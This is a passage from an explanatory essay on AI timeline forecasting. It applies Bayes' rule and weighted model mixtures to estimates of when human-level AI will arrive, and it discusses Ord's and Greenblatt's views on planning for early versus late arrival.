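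A financial crash would have a smaller effect on knowledge but could last a long time. After the internet boom ended in 2000, internet companies' revenue growth slowed about tenfold. If Nvidia's revenue growth slowed as much, the 5.4 doublings left before Erdil's threshold would take more than 50 years instead of about five. That is probably too pessimistic as a forecast of AI's abilities, because researchers would keep working and computers would keep getting cheaper, as they did after 2000. But even a milder crash could delay an arrival expected in the 2030s until the 2050s.

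## How to combine long-run estimates with current trends

A crash, a war or a ban could each add decades to a date taken from current trends, and the forecast dates already differ by more than a century. Davidson's base rate, moved to the end of 2026, gives AGI about a 3% chance within 10 years and 21% within 100. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. These forecasts have different targets, but they would disagree even if the target were the same. A forecaster who picks one method ignores any information the others provide, so it is more sensible to decide how much weight to give each.

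### Updating on the progress of 2025 and 2026

Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. Let *S* be the hypothesis that human-level AI is at most 15 years away, *D* the hypothesis that it is about a century away, and *E* the progress of 2025 and 2026. If these are the only two possibilities, then

P(*S* | *E*)/P(*D* | *E*) = P(*S*)/P(*D*) × P(*E* | *S*)/P(*E* | *D*)

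The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if human-level AI is near than if it is a century off. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability for *S*, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks progress this fast had a 50% chance if human-level AI is near and a 10% chance if it is a century off. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the new odds are 5 to 4 and her probability for *S* rises to 56%. The table shows the result for other starting points and ratios.

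| Starting probability that AI is near | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what recent progress means and still make very different forecasts, because only one of them started from Davidson's base rate.

The case for a high ratio is that a world still a century away from human-level AI would have to be peculiar. Its machines could already prove the Riemann hypothesis and finish a week's programming, yet they would be unable to do some ordinary kind of human work for another hundred years. Rob Wiblin put a milder version of this argument to Toby Ord in the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He finds it hard to believe that AGI could take until 2040 or 2045, because even on conservative projections developers will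 have 10,000 times as much computing power by 2040.

Ord doesn't share the intuition, for historical reasons. Researchers used to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to solve one of them could do everything else too. People thought this of chess, then Go, then fluent English, but each time a machine succeeded, there was more left to do. Mathematics has a similar history. Until the 20th century, mathematicians spent roughly half their time on numerical calculation, which calculators took over, and from about 1980 software took over most of their algebra. Nobody thought that either change meant human-level AI was close. We would expect to see impressive milestones whether human-level AI was near or far off.

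That keeps the ratio from being enormous but doesn't reduce it to 1, because a chess program could only play chess, whereas current models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. A ratio between 2 and 10 seems defensible. A ratio of 100 would mean that the past two years' progress had at most a 1% chance of happening in a world where human-level AI is a century off, and it is hard to be that sure after chess, Go and English.

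The evidence also has to include AI's disappointments, because updating only on successes such as new mathematical proofs makes the ratio too high. AI-run cafés and shops have lost money, and none of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work met its standards. Ord told 80,000 Hours that ten years ago people would have expected a machine that could prove new mathematical results to be able to run a café as well.

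How much someone should change their forecast after a new result also depends on what they expected. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but he pointed out that many people already assume radical progress every year. For them, a remarkable result may be only enough to keep their forecast unchanged.

Anyone who would move their forecast earlier after a fast year has to move it later after a slow one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it quite plausible that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast. When it wasn't, he moved his dates later and concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. With the invented figures above, a year without fast progress has a 50% chance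 if human-level AI is near and a 90% chance if it isn't, so a starting probability of 20% that it is near falls to 12%.

Opinion has swung much more than that. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how forecasts moved earlier after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then later again. By the time it came out, opinion was already turning back toward earlier dates. Wiblin cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and was calling them "alien tools" two months later. Real news contributed to the second swing, but when Wiblin went through the evidence point by point, he found it less decisive than it first looks.

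Forecasters who follow Bayes' rule can't expect next year's evidence to push their probability in a known direction, because they should already have made that change. Those who have moved their dates earlier in survey after survey were probably updating too little each time, while those whose dates swing back and forth with every new AI model are probably updating too much.

### Three models and their weights

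In practice there are more than two possibilities, and each method comes with a whole curve of probabilities. One way to combine them is to treat each curve as a model that might be right, give it a weight, and average. If *w* is a model's weight and *F*(*t*) is its probability of arrival within *t* years, the combined probability is

*F*(*t*) = *w*_A *F*_A(*t*) + *w*_B *F*_B(*t*) + *w*_C *F*_C(*t*)

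The three models here are invented. In model A, current trends continue until human-level AI arrives, probably within a few years. Model B has a constant hazard rate of 3% a year and a median of about 2049, close to the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI. Model C has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and a median of about 2165, not far from Hanson's date.

| Model | By 2040 | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
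|---|---|---|---|
| A: trends continue | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| B: 3% a year | 35% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| C: 0.5% a year | 7% | 39% | 63% |

The next table combines them with three sets of weights.

| Weights for A, B and C | By 2040 | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 65% | 87% | 93% |
| Equal | 46% | 78% | 88% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 28% | 71% | 83% |

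Someone who mostly trusts the current trend and someone who mostly doesn't differ by 37 percentage points on the probability of human-level AI by 2040. They differ by 16 points for the next century and only about 10 for the next two centuries. Most arguments about AI timelines are about the first of these periods.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to set the weights. If she started with equal weights on the three models and thinks recent progress was three times as likely under model A as under either of the others, she should now give model A 60% and the others 20% each. To give model A only 10% after the same update, she would have had to start with less than 4% on it.

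The century figure is less solid than it looks in the table, because all three rows give B and C equal weight. With model A kept at 10%, the chance within 100 years is 96% if B gets all the remaining weight and 45% if C does. Doubting the trend therefore isn't enough to settle the long-run question. The answer depends on how slow the alternative is, and the evidence for that comes from base rates and old surveys, not from METR's tasks.

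A forecaster should average the models' probabilities rather than their median dates. If model A's median is 2031, the average of the three medians is about 2082, but averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives a 69% chance of arrival by then. Model C is only one of the three models, but its median is so late that it makes the average date decades later.

The weights should also change as time passes. Suppose human-level AI has not arrived by 2040. Under model A, the chance of this was only 5%, so model A's weight falls from a third to about 3%, while model C's rises to 57%. The chance of arrival within the following 100 years would then be 64%, down from the same person's estimate of 78% in 2026. Such a long failure of the trend would seriously weaken forecasts of early arrival, but human-level AI would still be more likely than not within a century.

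Calling a forecast "long" means little unless you name the period. Someone with weights of 10%, 45% and 45% thinks human-level AI probably won't arrive by 2040 but probably will within a century. That person would be a sceptic in an AI company and a radical among people planning a pension system or a nuclear waste store. Some people who argue about timelines don't actually disagree. In his Forethought essay, Ord notes that one person may stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, while another stresses that 10 or 20 years is more likely, and he believes both claims.

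### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging forecasts works badly when they share evidence, because three forecasts that moved because of one event are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power aren't independent, although Sarma and colleagues describe them that way and think the signal is stronger because all of them have moved towards earlier dates. Researchers who answered the 2023 survey had seen ChatGPT. So had everyone trading on the markets, who could also read the survey and the models.

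Counting the same evidence twice can cause a large error. In the earlier example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raised a probability from 20% to 56%. Someone who counts it twice multiplies the odds by 25 and gets 86%.

To avoid this, a forecaster has to check what information each source already takes into account. The expert panel gave its AGI dates in April and May 2026, so they already reflect the progress of 2025, and it would be a mistake to raise the panel's estimate of 40% by 2050 because of that progress. Later events, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up, justify a change only to the extent that they would have surprised the panel. The 2023 survey came before reasoning models existed, so a forecaster who starts from it can count everything since.

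Results can overlap in the same way as opinions. AI's scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro both beat forecasts, and each might seem to deserve a likelihood ratio of 3, for a combined ratio of 9. But both scores are probably high largely because developers have become good at training models on work that a computer can check. Once a forecaster knows that, the second score is much less surprising, and the combined ratio may be little more than 3.

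Forecasters also influence one another. If a respected researcher moves her date towards her colleagues' and announces it, they may take it as confirmation and move their own dates towards hers. Greenblatt usually gives probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, so that other people don't count the same view twice. Few forecasters make clear whether they have adjusted their numbers towards other people's views.

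### Ord's case for a broad range

In *Broad Timelines*, published with Forethought in March 2026, Ord argues that most people should spread their probability widely over many dates rather than hold short or long timelines. He bases this on two facts about experts.

One reason to give a wide range of dates is that experts disagree, and have kept disagreeing while looking at the same evidence. Giving a narrow range means assuming there is almost no chance that an equally well-informed person who disagrees sees things more clearly, when the chance is about half. Experts in different fields also disagree, and nobody is in a good position to dismiss all the others, since economists have studied many waves of automation and psychologists know things about human abilities that AI researchers may not.

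Individual experts are also very unsure. Kokotajlo has one of the earliest medians of any well-known forecaster, but his 80% interval ran from nine months to 14 years, according to Ord in July 2026. Epoch AI once collected leading forecasts of transformative AI, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval is from three to 100 years away. He chose a high threshold, AI capable of taking over the world, because work on making AI safe must have produced results by the time AI reaches it.

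Even a simple model gives a wide interval. If the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving is constant, whatever its size, the 80% interval ends about 22 times as far away as it begins. Kokotajlo's range spans a factor of about 19, so it is roughly as wide as this model implies. Ord's spans a factor of 33. A forecaster normally has to be unsure about the rate itself to get a range that wide, and a mixture of models represents that uncertainty.

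Disagreement between forecasters widens the range further. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to combine the three forecasts from the 2023 dialogue, whose medians were 4, 13 and 40 years. If each forecaster had assumed a constant yearly chance, the average of their probability curves would have a median of about 11 years and an 80% interval from a little over one year to about 73 years. The end of that interval is more than 50 times as far away as its start, a much larger ratio than in any of the individual forecasts.

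It is unclear how much thought went into the late end of these ranges. Wiblin told Ord in the 80,000 Hours interview that the AI Futures Project has spent far more time modelling fast progress than slow. He worries that the long tail only reflects a sense that human-level AI might take much longer for unknown reasons. He also can't tell whether the tail represents technical difficulty or something like a war between the United States and China, which would call for quite different plans.

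Ord suspects that most forecasters leave out wars and bans and estimate when people could build transformative AI, whereas he wants to know when they will. He objects to "could" forecasts partly because they are hard to prove wrong. If 2040 arrives without transformative AI, the forecaster can always say that a pause delayed it. Wiblin defended the "could" date as a deadline by which governments must have decided whether to go ahead. Both dates are useful, but extrapolated trends mostly give the "could" date, so a forecaster should move it later before averaging it with estimates that already allow for bans and disasters.

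Ord's argument from disagreement shows that a confident forecaster should move some probability towards other people's views, but it doesn't show how much. Greenblatt agrees that the range of dates should be wide, but says that deferring to other experts doesn't make his own estimates much later.

### Planning for early and late arrival

A wide range of forecasts can be mistaken for permission to plan around any date within it. In an essay for Forethought, Ord imagines a government minister who hears that experts consider anything from one year to several decades credible, and who carries on with whatever plan suits the date he prefers. Ord compares him to the mayor of a town beside a volcano who hears that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, but acts as if there won't be one because the experts find that credible too. A responsible mayor would prepare an evacuation plan in case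 the volcano erupts within a year, and begin earthworks that could divert the lava if it erupts in ten.

Planning for the most likely date doesn't help either. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that AI would match top experts during the next American presidential term, more than for any other term. By that forecast, a government that prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may still be uncertain when the AI arrives, and by then it will be too late for most useful preparations.

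Ord advises spreading effort across early and late arrival. He thinks governments give early arrival far too little attention, but he worries that some people who already work on AI safety have gone too far the other way and no longer start projects that take more than a year or two to produce results. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. A book takes about five years from the first idea to having a real influence, so that risk reduces its expected value by only about a fifth. A book that was several times better than the author's next-best project would still be much better after that reduction.

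Greenblatt, who wrote the best-known reply, agrees with much of the essay but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival achieves more, because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to make concrete plans for a world that resembles the present one. He expects most of that work to remain useful even if AI comes late.

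A rough calculation shows what the two of them disagree about. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if AI arrives late and *L* if it arrives early, while a slow project is worth *M* if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the slow project is better when

*M* > 1 + *pL*/(1 − *p*)

The table gives the value that *M* must exceed. The chances come from Ord and Greenblatt and cover the next five years, though they are for somewhat different events. The values of *L* are invented.

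| Chance of early arrival | Quick work equally valuable either way (*L* = 1) | Five times as valuable if AI is early (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |

Ord's calculation for the book belongs in the top left corner of the table and Greenblatt's view in the bottom right. The arrival date explains only part of the difference between them, because even with Ord's 20%, a slow project has to be much more valuable to be worth doing if work on early arrival is as valuable as Greenblatt thinks.

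Ord largely conceded this. He told 80,000 Hours that he had concentrated too much on the chance of a project coming too late, and that Greenblatt was right about the other considerations. But he said they don't apply equally to everyone. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI policy by 2035 should probably keep going. So should Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who is looking for a fundamentally different way to make AI safe. Ord guesses that if the option that looks best for a person would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that human-level AI arrives early.

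He believes that slow projects often have very large payoffs. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members, now more than 10,000, give part of their income to charity. He thinks it has had thousands of times the effect of his own donations. This is weak evidence of what other founders can expect, because he could choose the example only after it had succeeded. If one new organisation in 20 achieves a hundredfold payoff and the rest achieve nothing, *M* is 5, which meets all but the last of the four thresholds in the table.

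The two also differ in how long today's work is likely to stay useful. Ord points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist nine years before his essay. By 2035 different companies or governments may be in the lead, China may have caught up in chips, and high unemployment may have made voters hostile to AI. Plans built around the present leaders could then be of little use, while a treaty that seems hopeless now might have wide support. Some people therefore have reason to prepare options that nobody can use yet.

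*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* recommends that people specialise, so that somebody is working on each period in which human-level AI might plausibly arrive. A researcher who could make next year's models safer should do that even if she thinks human-level AI will probably come late, because her work is worthwhile as long as there is a reasonable chance that it will come early.

Governments can also decide in advance what would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely they are. They suggest watching for events such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind a late forecast. In METR's latest measurements, the best models complete tasks of about one working week with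 a 50% success rate. At the current doubling time, they would reach two weeks in about March 2027, so a government that wants to use the first signal has only a few months to decide how it would respond.
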